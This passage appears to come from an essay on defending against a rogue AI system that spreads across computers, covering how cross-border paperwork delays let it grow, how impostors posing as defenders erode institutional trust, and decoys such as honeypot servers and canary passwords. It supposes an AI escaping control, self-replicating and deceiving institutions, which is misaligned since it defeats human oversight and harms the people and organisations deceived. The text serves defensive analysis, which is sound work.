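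The delay could let a rogue system spread much further. Suppose the number of computers it controls doubles every day, and a defender needs a day to satisfy the authorities in each of five countries. If the defender approaches them in turn, the system grows 32-fold before the last one agrees. If the defender approaches all five at once, the system only doubles, and if the defender completed the paperwork the year before, the system hardly grows at all. A real defender can usually register in advance, exchange telephone numbers and take part in a practice emergency, because it exists before the crisis and expects to exist afterwards. An impostor can try to do the same, but it then has to maintain its false identity for months among people who may check it.

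A rogue system could also gain from failed attempts at impersonation. If institutions receive enough false appeals from "defenders", they may start to ignore the real ones, or demand a court order where they once accepted a phone call. Parents in Pakistan turned away genuine vaccinators after the CIA's sham vaccination campaign became public, and a genuine defender might meet the same distrust after a well-known AI fraud. This distrust would do little harm to the impostor, which has other ways to act, but it would hinder a defender who depends on being believed.

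The defender also cannot offset the rogue system's advantage by deceiving institutions itself. It may not forge a court order when a judge is slow, or use another agency's name to get faster answers. Both are illegal and would make its later requests harder to believe.

An authorised defender can use some deception, much as the law of war bans perfidy but permits decoys. A defender may set up a server that contains nothing of value and watch who breaks in. A police force could leave a false password in its own files that no employee would use. If someone logged in with it, the force would know that a thief had read those files, and could telephone the companies that trust emails from its address before the thief wrote to them.
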